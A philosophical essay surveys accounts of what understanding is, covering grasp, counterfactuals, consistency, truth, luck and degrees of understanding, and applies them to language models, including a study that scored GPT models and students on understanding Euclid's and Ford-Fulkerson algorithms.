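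Strevens proposes that grasping a property is being able to recognise instances of it. The student can determine the effective population in the cases he has memorised but not in countless others, whereas an expert can do it for a new kind of animal. Grasp therefore varies with accuracy (how reliably someone tells instances from non-instances) and scope (the range of instances they can recognise). Recognition doesn't require theory, since dog owners grasp what a dog is without any view about what ultimately makes something a dog. People can use instruments to recognise instances, but they can't depend on help from others. Someone who picks out fossil trilobites only because they are labelled doesn't thereby grasp what a trilobite is. By the same standard, a language model that applies a physical law only when the question names it gives little evidence of grasping the law.

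Hills counts the use of information as part of understanding, but Strevens does not count it as part of grasp. In his example, a child who can do arithmetic has just learned that a prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself. The child can recognise primes but can do almost nothing else with them. Strevens says the child firmly grasps what a prime is, but concedes that this grasp is only a first step towards understanding the place of primes among the numbers. That seems a fair description of the child, but it means the theory is incomplete as an account of understanding. An explanation has parts and relations between them. Strevens thinks recognition can be extended to the relations too, but he develops the idea mainly for simple properties.

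### Understanding that nobody has put into words

The student has an explanation but lacks understanding. Peter Lipton (2009) argued that people can also understand something without having an explanation. He identifies understanding with the benefits that explanations bring: knowing what caused something, whether it had to happen, whether it could have happened, and how it fits with other things. He then looks for people who get these benefits in other ways. Khalifa examines Lipton's cases in detail in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*.

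In one of Lipton's examples, someone watches an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, and comes to see why planets sometimes appear to reverse their paths across the sky, but may be unable to put it into words. In another, a scientist has become expert at running a complicated machine and knows what causes what inside it, but can't say how. Lipton also borrows an example from Thomas Kuhn, in which a scientist learns from solved problems and sees that a new problem is like an old one, without being able to state the similarity.

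Another example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. If heavier objects fell faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one would hold it back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it would also fall faster. It can't do both, so heavier objects don't fall faster. Someone who follows this argument sees that the rate of fall can't depend on weight. Lipton thinks they also understand why it doesn't, although the argument only derives a contradiction from the alternative and doesn't directly show what the rate does depend on.

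Khalifa grants that all these people understand something, but replies that explanation is still the ideal, because in every case some available explanation would give them more understanding. For example, Dan knows from handling a device that flipping a switch makes it oscillate, but he can't put this into words. Emily knows and can do everything Dan can, and she can also put it into words. Khalifa also questions whether Dan lacks an explanation. If Dan flips the switch to show somebody how the device works, he is doing much the same as someone who explains it in sign language.

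On this reply, explanation still matters to understanding, but it no longer has to be spoken. The reply works less well for people who can state an explanation they have only memorised. Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, describes a student who has memorised that gravitational acceleration depends on the net forces on an object rather than on its mass. Khalifa says that rote learners in general have some understanding, though they could have more. But it would be odd to rank this student above someone who has never heard of net forces but has worked through Galileo's argument.

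Linda Zagzebski defends a stronger link between understanding and words. She holds that understanding, unlike some knowledge, is always transparent to the person who has it, and that this transparency goes with being able to state one's reasons. Chicken-sexers can know whether a chick is male without being able to say how they know. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands the US Civil War but can't explain it or describe how its parts were related.

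That may be because the example is a war. A good car mechanic can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. If she can do this but can't explain how, few people would say that she doesn't understand engines. Grimm therefore holds that people can understand things they can't put into words. The claim that people can tell whether they understand something is also doubtful, since they often think they understand how a helicopter stays up until they try to explain it. So whether someone must be able to explain T in order to understand it seems to depend on T. A language model is in the opposite position from the mechanic, since it produces words easily.

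### Reasons to expect consistency

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that understanding a subject means grasping the explanatory and conceptual connections among pieces of information about it. The information must therefore be consistent. A student might write on one page that the South seceded to protect slavery and on the next that secession had nothing to do with slavery, but no single account of the war can include both claims. Kvanvig also requires more than consistency. "Ammonia is polar" and "Lincoln was tall" are consistent, but neither helps anyone to understand the other.

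Robert Brandom holds that understanding a concept means being able to place it in a network of inferences. Anyone who calls a ball crimson is committed to its being red, and can't also call it green all over. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things has no such commitments, so on Brandom's view it lacks the concept, even if it is as accurate as a person. (Strevens describes recognition as a kind of inference, so the parrot may not understand "red" on his recognition theory either.) If someone said that the ball was crimson and green all over, and saw no difficulty, we would doubt that he knew what the words meant. So if Brandom is right about meaning, knowing what even a single word means requires some consistency.

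### Why perfect consistency is too much to ask

Neither argument shows that someone who understands a subject never contradicts themselves. Christopher Cherniak pointed out in the 1980s that finite minds could not even check. The most direct way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to go through every combination of true and false. With 138 logically independent statements, there are

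2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

combinations. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each one in the time light takes to cross a proton, and calculated that 20 billion years would not be enough. Cleverer methods do far better on many sets of beliefs, but nobody has one that is fast on all of them. Cherniak proposed a weaker condition, that a rational believer gets rid of *some* contradictions *some* of the time.

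Contradiction can even be reasonable, as the preface paradox shows. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. In the preface she writes that the book surely contains mistakes, because long books always do. These beliefs can't all be true, but it is hard to say which she should give up. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each, the probability that they are all true is

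0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so she would be foolish to leave out the warning. Her inconsistency does not suggest that she fails to understand her subject. A person who was certain that 300 claims contained no mistake would understand it less well, or at least would understand less about books.

People also hold inconsistent beliefs without bringing them together. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he once thought Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He still found his way around well enough because he relied on different beliefs on different occasions. Lewis understood a good deal about the layout of Princeton, but not how the street lay in relation to the railway.

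These cases give more excuse for some contradictions than for others. The author's contradiction involves 301 beliefs, and she would defend any one of them however the question was worded. Someone who answers yes to a question and no when it is reworded contradicts himself on a single point. Lewis's case is closer to this, since what he believed depended on what brought the matter to mind. But if slight rewording changed his answers about every street in town, there would be little reason to say that he had a picture of Princeton at all. Judging understanding therefore requires looking at where the contradictions fall and how easily they arise, which a count of them leaves out.

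### Coherent mistakes and conflicting values

Consistency is much easier to reject as a *sufficient* condition for understanding. Kelp imagines someone who invents a detailed story in which the Indian elephant evolved from pygmy elephants that lived at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. She can draw inferences from the story, correct small errors and say what would follow if parts of it were different, but she is no closer to understanding how elephants evolved. Kelp adds that it would be unacceptable for a biology professor to teach such a story as an alternative to the standard theory.

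The example is also a problem for ability-based theories that require only a representation someone can manipulate. Hills avoids this problem because her list requires the explanations to be correct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme consequence of not requiring truth. Two people could each deny everything the other believes about a subject and still count as understanding it equally well.

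For some subjects, consistency may not be a good guide. Matthieu Queloz argued in 2025 that people who expect language models to arrive at an accurate picture of the world often assume that truth is systematic. True statements about chemistry don't contradict one another, and many support one another, so a model could use what it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training text. Queloz doubts that truths about values fit together this way. If a friend asks what you thought of her terrible play, honesty is a reason to tell her and kindness is a reason not to, and there may be no further truth that determines the right balance.

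This need not be a contradiction, since "honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours not telling her" can both be true. But what someone learns from this case may not settle the next one, where the friend is ill or the play opens tomorrow. A system that always put honesty first would be predictable and pass most tests of consistency, yet it could understand friendship less well than someone who was torn between honesty and kindness. This makes consistency a weaker test of understanding in ethics, though not in chemistry. It doesn't excuse a system that changes its moral advice because the question is worded differently.

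### What if things had been different?

James Woodward holds that an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. In Khalifa's example, a firm hired Jones because of his long experience. Charlie knows that Jones had long experience and that he got the job, but has no idea whether the firm would have hired him without the experience. So it is doubtful that Charlie knows that Jones got the job *because* of it.

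Grimm describes the state of mind that lets people answer such questions. They have something like a map, with points for features that can vary and arrows from causes to effects. The map is "mobile", because changing one feature changes everything that depends on it. In the father's map of the fire, arrows run from the bare terminals to the spark, from the spark to the burning box, and from the box to the house. If he imagines tape over the terminals, the spark and the fire disappear, but if he imagines a box of a different colour, nothing else changes. The daughter has only the sentence "old batteries caused the fire", which gives her no features to vary.

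The arrows matter because two things can occur together without either depending on the other. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. Someone who has only noticed the pattern can predict a storm from the barometer as well as a meteorologist can, but might also expect to prevent the storm by pushing the needle back up. The meteorologist's map has arrows from pressure to both the needle and the storm but none between those two, so it shows that moving the needle by hand would not affect the storm.

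Some what-if questions are too easy to test for understanding. In an example Morita takes from Xingming Hu, a child says her toy car is moving because she pushed it, but can't say what would have happened if she hadn't. Hu concludes that she doesn't even know that the push caused the movement. So knowing a cause requires being able to answer some what-if questions. Morita thinks these answers come from knowing what "cause" means. Anyone who has that concept can say "no batteries, no fire" without knowing anything about batteries. To show understanding, a person has to answer questions that require more than knowing what "cause" means, such as whether AA batteries would have done the same.

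Someone can answer harder questions correctly and still not know what actually happened. In another of Lipton's cases, Baker, the better boxer, is due to take a dive in the tenth round of a rigged match, but Able floors him with a lucky uppercut in the fifth. The punch is how Able won, but he would still have won if he had missed, so in the simplest sense his victory did not depend on it. A gambler who knows about the fix but didn't see the fight can say correctly that Able was bound to win, and may have no idea why the fight ended when it did. One can repair the test by asking what would have happened with neither the punch nor the fix, but only someone who already knows a good deal about the fight would think to ask that.

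Sensitivity in a narrow range is also easy to achieve. A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold and is unaffected by irrelevant features of the room, but few people would say that it understands warmth. The requirement is demanding only when the range is wide and includes new cases, and none of these philosophers says exactly how wide it has to be.

Kelp argues that understanding doesn't require an ability to work things out. He describes a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but is completely passive and can't draw inferences. Kelp thinks it would still understand everything. Defenders of ability-based theories can deny this, and Block's table of conversations makes their denial more plausible, since it too contains every answer and works nothing out. Kelp's being differs from the table because it *knows* the answers and how they are connected.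 But that difference supports the claim that knowledge is enough for understanding only if one already accepts that a being that can't reason could know such things. Even if the being does understand, it doesn't show that understanding is possible without sensitivity in a weaker sense, because it knows how things would have been different.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Everyone in this debate wants understanding to have some connection with the facts. Catherine Elgin argues that philosophers often make the connection too tight. The ideal gas law says that

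PV = nRT

where P is a gas's pressure, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Halve the volume at the same temperature, and the pressure doubles. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another, so no real gas obeys it exactly. Scientists still use it to understand gases. Elgin also mentions a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes, when in fact humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. The child understands more about evolution than a classmate who thinks that humans didn't evolve. Copernicus had the Earth going round the Sun in a circle, and that was an advance in understanding even though the orbit is an ellipse.

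Pritchard replies that scientists accept the gas law without believing it. They know it is a useful fiction, and a scientist who took it literally would understand gases less well. This is a good answer for the gas law but a weaker one for the child and Copernicus, who believed what they said.

Kvanvig takes a position in between, allowing false beliefs about details but not about anything central to the subject. However, it is hard to say what is central. The child doesn't understand if her central belief is that humans descended from apes, which is false, but she may understand if it is that humans descended from earlier animals of a different kind, which is true. What she says may not settle which of these is her central belief.

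If understanding did not require truth at all, a coherent set of false beliefs would be enough, and even a coherent hallucination would count. It would also make no sense for a student who gets a bad grade to say "I thought I understood this subject", which takes back the claim to have understood it. Elgin does not drop the requirement of truth altogether. Gordon (2019), in *Elgin on understanding*, notes that Elgin thinks grasping a subject takes a kind of know-how as well as a coherent body of information. A seven-year-old who can use her simple idea to ask why chimpanzees have hands shows more of this know-how than one who can only recite the idea.

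### Whether understanding can come by luck

Kelp thinks that even if the story about ocean-dwelling elephants turned out to be true, it would not have improved its inventor's understanding. Kvanvig's case of the reader who accidentally misreads false history as true suggests that he is more tolerant of luck. But he still requires people to follow the evidence they have, and the inventor had no evidence for her story.

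Pritchard and Hills think understanding is compatible with some kinds of luck but not others. If someone makes up a story about the fire to deceive the homeowner, and it happens to be correct, the homeowner doesn't understand why his house burned down. But suppose he happens to ask the one person who knows, while everyone else in town has a plausible but mistaken theory. Pritchard says the homeowner can then understand why the fire started, but doesn't *know* why, because he could easily have asked someone else. Finn Dellsén similarly argues that if an engine works as you think it does, you still understand it after getting misleading evidence that your teacher was unreliable, even if you no longer know how it works.

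These verdicts fit the view that understanding is an ability, because the mechanic can fix the engine however she learned to. Other philosophers, including Grimm and Khalifa, have argued that understanding is no more compatible with luck than knowledge is, and surveys of ordinary people's judgements have given mixed results. The dispute matters for language models because their training text often contains both correct and mistaken accounts of the same event. A model might end up with the correct account of a fire only because more people happened to repeat it. If the model could also say what would have happened with tape over the terminals, it could still count as understanding the fire on Pritchard's and Hills's reasoning, but on the stricter view its luck would count against it.

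## Is understanding a matter of degree?

Some disputes about understanding become less serious if understanding comes in degrees. One is whether someone can understand by luck, like the homeowner who happened to ask the one person in town who knew why his house burned down. In *Explicating Objectual Understanding*, Baumberger (2019) holds that this sort of luck makes someone's understanding worse but need not remove it. Philosophers who accept this may still disagree about the smaller question of whether the homeowner understands well enough for the word to apply.

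People can have quite different reasons for refusing to say yes or no when asked whether a language model understands chemistry. Some of those reasons still leave a yes-or-no question to answer, so asking how well the model understands chemistry may not replace asking whether it does.

### Degrees, dimensions, thresholds and senses

Understanding has degrees. Khalifa gives the example of Susan, a leading atmospheric physicist, and Bill, her first-year student. Both understand why the sky is blue, but Susan grasps far more of the causes and of how they fit with deeper principles.

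The claim that understanding has several dimensions goes further than the claim that it has degrees. It means that one person can understand something better than another person in one respect and worse in another. Khalifa compares someone who has an extremely accurate explanation but a weak grasp of the evidence for it with someone who knows the evidence well but has a less accurate explanation. Temperature has degrees but only one dimension, since nothing is hotter than something else in one respect and colder in another.

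The threshold for understanding may also be vague. Whether someone is tall depends only on their height, which can be measured to the millimetre, yet no exact height separates tall people from everyone else. But an exam can be marked from 0 to 100 and have an exact pass mark, so something can come in degrees without having a vague threshold.

"Understand" may have several senses. Khalifa's examples include understanding German, understanding how to play the trumpet and understanding that someone might not enjoy a book. A trumpeter who knows no German has one kind of understanding and lacks another, which is different from partly understanding one thing.

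The threshold for understanding can also change with context, which is different from being vague. Khalifa says that he understands why his car moves by a driver's standards, because he knows that pressing the pedal makes it go, but not by a repair shop's. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, describes a child who explains that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. A teacher might say that the child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun, but take it back if the same answer came up in an astrophysics seminar. The child would know as much as before, and the teacher would not mean that the child has no understanding at all. Someone who says that a language model "doesn't really understand" law may likewise mean only that it understands law less well than a good lawyer does.

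### Some understanding or none

Even if understanding comes in degrees, whether a system has any is still a yes-or-no question, just as a bottle can be a third or two-thirds full but either contains some water or doesn't. Searle puts the computer's understanding at zero. If he is right, better and worse language models differ in something other than understanding.

Khalifa's definitions separate these questions. Minimal understanding is whatever anyone must have to understand something at all, and someone who lacks it can't understand that thing better than anyone else does. Ideal understanding is understanding that is logically impossible to improve on. "Susan understands why the sky is blue" is true in a given context if Susan has minimal understanding and comes close enough to the ideal for that context. A language model could therefore fall short of a demanding standard, as Bill would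 among physicists, or it could lack minimal understanding and so not understand to any degree.

According to Kelp, someone understands a subject as well as possible if they know everything about it and how all of it is connected, and other people understand it better or worse depending on how close their knowledge comes to this. On this view, we can correctly say that someone understands the subject, without specifying a degree, if they know enough to perform a task determined by the context. Kelp reports an example from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, in which primary school teachers would say that a person understands the geography of Scotland but a committee hiring a geography professor would not.

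An advantage of Kelp's measure is that all relevant knowledge can count, including what people learn from Galileo's argument about falling bodies, even if that argument explains nothing. It is less clear how to measure someone's distance from complete, well-connected knowledge. One student may know every battle of the US Civil War but little about what connected them, while another knows a few events and exactly how each led to the next. Both are far from complete, well-connected knowledge, and it isn't obvious who is closer.

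Kelp's account also leaves open whether a system has any understanding at all, which depends on whether it knows anything. Chen and colleagues point out that philosophers usually take knowledge to involve true belief, and that it is controversial whether current AI systems have beliefs. If they have none, they presumably haven't begun to approach complete knowledge, however many questions they answer correctly.

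### Baumberger's three dimensions

Baumberger prefers not to start from either end of the scale. He argues that if a list of minimum conditions omits something that makes understanding better, it is unclear why good understanding isn't just understanding plus something else. If the list includes everything that makes understanding better, it will usually be too demanding. He applies this argument to Grimm, who thinks that young children and higher animals have a basic kind of understanding because they reliably grasp what depends on what. Grimm's "reflective" understanding also requires being able to put these dependencies into words, which a more reliable grasp of more dependencies would not provide.

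Baumberger's own account says directly what it is to understand a subject to some degree. A person understands a subject by means of a theory only if they are sufficiently committed to the theory. How well they understand the subject then depends on

1. how well they grasp the theory,
2. how well the theory fits the facts, and
3. how well justified their commitment to it is.

Grasping a theory means being able to use it. Someone with a minimal grasp can follow other people's applications of it and restate them, while someone with a good grasp can apply it to new cases. Baumberger imagines two climate scientists who can both run the same climate model and interpret the results. Only one can say roughly, without rerunning the model, how the results would change if part of it were different. She understands climate change better, although both have the same model and equally good reasons to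 trust it.

A model fits the facts to the extent that it resembles what it represents in the respects that matter for a given purpose. Older climate models took the amounts of greenhouse gases largely as given, whereas newer ones also represent processes that help determine those amounts, such as the carbon cycle. Other things being equal, scientists who use the newer models understand the climate better. A better fit does not always improve predictions. If a model already has an error about humidity, representing clouds more faithfully can make its overall results worse, because the old errors no longer partly cancel out. Baumberger thinks the more faithful model still improves understanding as long as it performs reasonably well. On this view, EQUATION, the program that computes how far an object falls, could give more understanding than the table LOOK-UP, even though EQUATION scores lower.

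Justification includes whether the theory is consistent with itself and with background knowledge, how well it accommodates the evidence, and whether the person can judge these matters without relying on colleagues. It also includes how reliable the person's way of choosing theories is, so someone who arrives at a theory by luck is less justified in holding it.

Commitment works differently, in that more of it doesn't make anyone understand better. It is more like a policy of using a theory when a relevant question comes up. It doesn't require belief, since nobody believes that a simplified climate model is exactly true. Baumberger tests whether understanding requires commitment on Wilkenfeld's example of Richard, a scientist who works out correctly that failed seals made the space shuttle *Challenger* explode. A cover-up then convinces Richard that his account is probably wrong, so he stops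 using it. Wilkenfeld takes the case to show that people can understand without believing. Baumberger replies that Richard's model makes the explosion understandable to other people, but not to Richard himself. He admits that it is hard to find a case that proves commitment necessary.

Baumberger treats commitment as a policy and grasp as an ability, so on this view a research group, or a scientist together with a computer, can understand something. The same reasoning might apply to a language model. But if a model attributes a house fire to batteries under one wording of a question and to arson under another, it is hard to say which account the model has a policy of using. On Baumberger's view, this kind of inconsistency could count against the model having any understanding of the fire, as well as against the quality of its understanding.

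The account is surprisingly generous in granting minimal understanding to anyone who is committed to a theory and does fairly well on just one of the three dimensions. Even the inventor of Kelp's story about ocean-dwelling elephants would apparently qualify if she accepted the story, because she can use it so well. Baumberger adds that in hardly any context should we call this "understanding" without qualification. Minimal understanding is therefore too small an achievement to settle much about language models.

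### When each system is better at something

Baumberger does not say how much each dimension counts, and one of his reviewers objected that his account therefore leaves many comparisons undecided. Comparing two imaginary systems on breadth and reliability illustrates the difficulty. Here, breadth is the share of a subject that a system can deal with, and reliability is how often it is right about the parts it covers.

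| | Breadth | Reliability | Equal weights | Reliability counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| System B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

With equal weights, A understands the subject better. If reliability counts three times as much as breadth, B does, with a score of (0.5 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.80 against A's (0.9 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.675. The order changes when reliability counts 4/3 times as much as breadth, even though neither system has changed. A system that scored 0.9 on both dimensions would beat A and B whenever both dimensions have positive weight.

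The purpose can determine the weights. If a job has five steps that must all be right, and errors are independent across steps, A will finish 0.6⁵ or about 8% of such jobs correctly and B 0.9⁵ or about 59%. A user with long jobs on topics that both systems cover should care mostly about reliability, whereas someone looking for ideas to check might prefer A. Baumberger makes a similar point about climate models. A close fit with the facts matters most for regional forecasts, but a simple model that students can grasp is often better for teaching.

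He replies to the reviewer that people can use their judgements about some cases to set the weights and their judgements about other cases to test them, much as scientists fit a model to part of their data and test it on the rest. That could work where people agree about the cases. It is less promising for language models, because people disagree about whether the models understand anything.

Averaging also assumes that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Baumberger allows for either a combined threshold, which permits such trade-offs, or a separate threshold for each dimension. If the subject were medicine and reliability had its own minimum of 0.8, A would not count as understanding it even with perfect breadth. A dimension can even be indispensable, just as a rectangle with zero width has no area, however long it is. So someone can accept that understanding has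 several dimensions and still think that a machine has no understanding, if the machine scores zero on an indispensable dimension.

### Differences in kind

The case for an all-or-nothing view depends on some such indispensable dimension. For Searle, it is knowing what symbols mean. Other philosophers suggest experience. Kim reports David Bourget's argument that understanding has an irreducibly conscious character. Chen and colleagues give an example that might support Bourget. Someone can know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, then see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn and appreciate the difference in a new way. This new appreciation may be a deeper version of the understanding they already had, or a different kind of understanding that a being without consciousness could never have.

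If two things differ in kind, adding more of what one already has won't make it more like the other. Adding entries to LOOK-UP raises its score, but no entry brings it closer to representing how distance depends on time. If language models are like LOOK-UP in this respect, improving their scores would not bring them closer to understanding.

A very high standard can make understanding look all-or-nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato's *episteme*, which scholars sometimes translate as "understanding", seems to require a grasp of the basic elements of reality. Almost everyone falls short of that standard, but some people may still understand more than others.

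Daniel Dennett rejected the idea that understanding needs an extra ingredient. According to Kim's summary of Dennett's 2017 position, living things often have "competence without comprehension", meaning that they exploit features of the world without knowing how or why this works. But Dennett held that comprehension itself consists of many such competences, and that the apparent gap between the two is an illusion. On this view, a system can partly comprehend something, and full comprehension is nothing more than enough partial comprehension of the right sort.

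Learning to count fits this picture. A small child may recite "one, two, three" like a rhyme. Later she can hand over three blocks when asked, and later still she can say that seven is one more than six without counting. There may be no particular day on which she came to understand numbers. The example counters the argument that if no single step produces understanding, no series of steps could. It also suggests that the line between some understanding and none may be vague, so for some systems there could be no definite answer to whether they understand anything at all.

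However, the growing table shows that not every accumulation leads to comprehension. A defender of Dennett can reply that new entries only repeat one competence, while the child acquires different competences that work together. That seems right, but we still have to find out which competences a language model has and how they combine. Dennett's view also won't persuade someone who thinks that understanding requires experience, because it leaves experience out.

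### Kim's three quantities

Kim thinks that the dispute has lasted so long partly because people treat understanding as one property. In place of a single yes or no, Kim proposes three dimensions:

U = (S, M, P)

S is structure, the degree to which relations among things in the world reappear among a system's internal representations. In symbols, if f takes a thing to its representation, then for any two things w₁ and w₂

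R_Z(f(w₁), f(w₂)) ≈ R_W(w₁, w₂)

where R_W is a relation in the world, such as how close two cities are, and R_Z is the similarity between their representations. M is self-modelling, the degree to which the system has access to its own internal states, so that its reports about them change when the states do. P is experience.

A system can be high on one of these and low on another. A strong chess player may see the structure of a position at a glance but be unable to say how, which is high S with low M. Raw pain is an experience that involves little or no grasp of how the world is organised. A honeybee's dance encodes the distance, direction and quality of food, but nobody knows whether the bee experiences anything. Kim credits current language models with substantial structure and limited self-modelling, and leaves open whether they have experience. The three may affect one another, since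 a system with no internal structure would have nothing to report on.

Kim's treatment of the Chinese room is less convincing. Kim rates the room high on experience, because the man inside is conscious, but near zero on structure and self-modelling, and concludes that experience alone is not enough for understanding. But the man's experience is of shuffling papers, and it is doubtful that this experience belongs to the whole room. It is also unclear whether the structure is near zero, since Searle supposes that the rulebook produces perfect answers, and a book that good would probably have to reflect a great deal about the world.

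Kim's proposal helps people notice when they are disagreeing about different things, but it doesn't say which dimensions a system needs in order to understand. Someone who thinks S and M are enough will credit language models with some understanding, while someone who thinks P is essential will wait for evidence about P. Kim regards this question as open, and doesn't assume that S and M can be measured on a simple scale.

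### What makes understanding deeper

"Deeper" is ambiguous too, and Chen and colleagues explain what it would mean on each of their accounts. On a model-based account, a deeper understanding involves more basic principles. Newton's laws go deeper than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, because one can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's. On an ability-based account, a deeper understanding allows better or wider-ranging performance, including on questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

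If causal history matters, a system understands something more deeply when its connections to that thing are more numerous, more direct or more accurate. A system that learned about strawberries from pictures and text would plausibly understand them better than one that learned from text alone. If experience matters, deeper understanding could mean richer experience, so someone who has tasted strawberries would understand them better than someone who has only read about them.

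These rankings can conflict. Developers sometimes train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". If the student answered exactly as well as the teacher, the two would be equal on an ability-based account, but the student's connection to the world would be less direct. Similarly, LOOK-UP contains no principle, but its observations may give it a closer connection to falling objects than EQUATION has. A claim that one model understands more deeply than another is therefore incomplete unless the kind of depth is specified.

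### A scale for understanding algorithms

An algorithm is an unusually good test case because one can write it down completely, which leaves less room to argue that a system trained on text has missed part of the subject. In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, Reid and Vempala (2025) set out five levels of understanding an algorithm and tested students and language models on them. They define understanding in terms of abilities.

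One of their two algorithms is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues until nothing is left over. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, so the answer is 3. The levels, with examples from this algorithm, are:

1. *Execution.* Get the right answer in simple cases, such as 24 and 15.
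2. *Step-by-step evaluation.* Show each step in a harder case, such as 462 and 948.
3. *Representation.* Write a program or clear instructions that work for any two numbers.
4. *Exemplification and explanation.* Find an example with a given property, such as the number below 55 that makes the method take the most steps with 55. (It is 34.) Or explain the method to a particular listener, such as a student who struggles with remainders.
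5. *Extrapolation and counterfactual reasoning.* Decide whether a change would make a difference, and give a counterexample to a false claim. For instance, doubling the larger number doesn't always add steps: 3 and 2 take two divisions, but 6 and 2 take one. Or explain in words why certain numbers are the worst case.

Reid and Vempala class the first three levels as shallow learning and note that a fixed script could pass them. Their formal definition of the first level is even easier to satisfy than it looks. It requires right answers on every input the algorithm can handle within some memory and time limits, but it doesn't say how high those limits must be. It also lets a system use a different method internally, so someone who finds the largest common divisor of 24 and 15 by listing all the divisors of each would count as understanding Euclid's method at this level.

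The second algorithm, Ford-Fulkerson, finds how much can flow through a network, such as how much traffic can get from an airport to a stadium when each road has a limited capacity. It repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and fills it, keeping track of flow that it may later need to redirect.

Reid and Vempala recruited 34 students from algorithms courses. They left out those who said that they didn't understand the algorithm or who answered less than half of the questions, which left 13 undergraduates and 10 doctoral students. They also tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024, giving each version 30 randomised quizzes on each algorithm. Each answer received a mark from 0 to 2. For explanations, the marks depended equally on correctness, suitability for the listener and how well the explanation conveyed the idea. The average marks, from the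 extended version of the paper by Reid and Vempala, were:

| Algorithm and level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Undergraduates | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid: 1, execution | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Euclid: 2, steps | 1.23 | 1.57 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Euclid: 3, program | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Euclid: 4, example | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
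| Euclid: 4, explanation | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Euclid: 5, extrapolation | 0.67 | 1.80 | 1.77 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Euclid: 5, counterfactual | 0.17 | 1.47 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Flow: 1, execution | 1.00 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Flow: 2, steps | 0.43 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Flow: 3, program | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Flow: 4, example | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
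| Flow: 4, explanation | 0.76 | 1.76 | 1.69 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Flow: 5, extrapolation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 1.40 |
| Flow: 5, counterfactual | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.73 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The students as a group did best on the first level and steadily worse up to the fifth, as expected if the levels measure depth. Doctoral students did better than undergraduates on the top two levels, but the differences on the lower levels were not statistically significant. GPT-4 and GPT-4o performed about equally, and both beat GPT-3.5 on every question. GPT-4 came close to the doctoral students overall but did worse than they did on the fifth level.

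The levels work less well as a single scale for the models. GPT-4 was better at writing programs than at working through the steps of a calculation, whereas the students showed the opposite pattern. On the flow algorithm, GPT-4 averaged 1.76 for explanations but only 0.13 when it had to give an example showing why the algorithm must keep track of flow it could redirect. When asked for a network that the algorithm would fill in exactly six rounds, six of nine students described six separate routes side by side, and the other three didn't try. No GPT version produced such a network. The students who answered had probably found a shortcut that the models missed.

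The ranking therefore depends on the weights here as well. The top two levels for the flow algorithm are examples and extrapolation, where doctoral students average 1.50 and GPT-4 averages 0.38, and explaining in words, where the students average 1.00 and GPT-4 averages 1.77. The students lead by 1.25 to 1.07 with equal weights, but GPT-4 leads by 1.42 to 1.13 if explaining in words counts three times as much.

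The models also made mistakes that no student made. GPT-3.5 offered a "counterexample" to the true statement that the GCD of three numbers a, b and c equals the GCD of GCD(a, b) and GCD(b, c), but both sides came to 2. GPT-4 identified its failed counterexamples but kept generating more, and some of its answers ended in nonsense. It also added words like "usually" to statements that are always true, which made them false.

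Reid and Vempala conclude that GPT-4 had a functional understanding of both algorithms, though not a fully robust one. They say their results don't establish that it understood the algorithms better than undergraduates did, because the group of students was small and they may have been tired. Some student averages come from only a handful of people. The models are also old, so their scores are not evidence of what current models can do. The more lasting result is that success at a higher level did not guarantee success at a lower one. Students who can explain an algorithm well can usually run it, but these models sometimes could not.

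### Right 80% of the time

Suppose a system answers 80 out of 100 questions about a subject correctly. One could say that it understands the subject to a lesser degree than a system that gets them all right, or that it understands only some of the time. The score alone gives no reason to prefer either description.

If a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, its 20 mistakes may all concern one part of the subject, just as EQUATION's mistakes all concern the effects of air, and it may understand the rest perfectly well. If the questions are yes-or-no, it might instead know 60 answers and guess the other 40, getting 20 of those right. In both cases it would be misleading to say that it has 80% of a full understanding of each question.

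The mistakes may instead come only in long calculations. Someone who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head but loses track with six-digit numbers has run out of memory, but understands multiplication just as well. Reid and Vempala allow for this by limiting the first level to simple inputs, and add that one could define every level to tolerate some failures.

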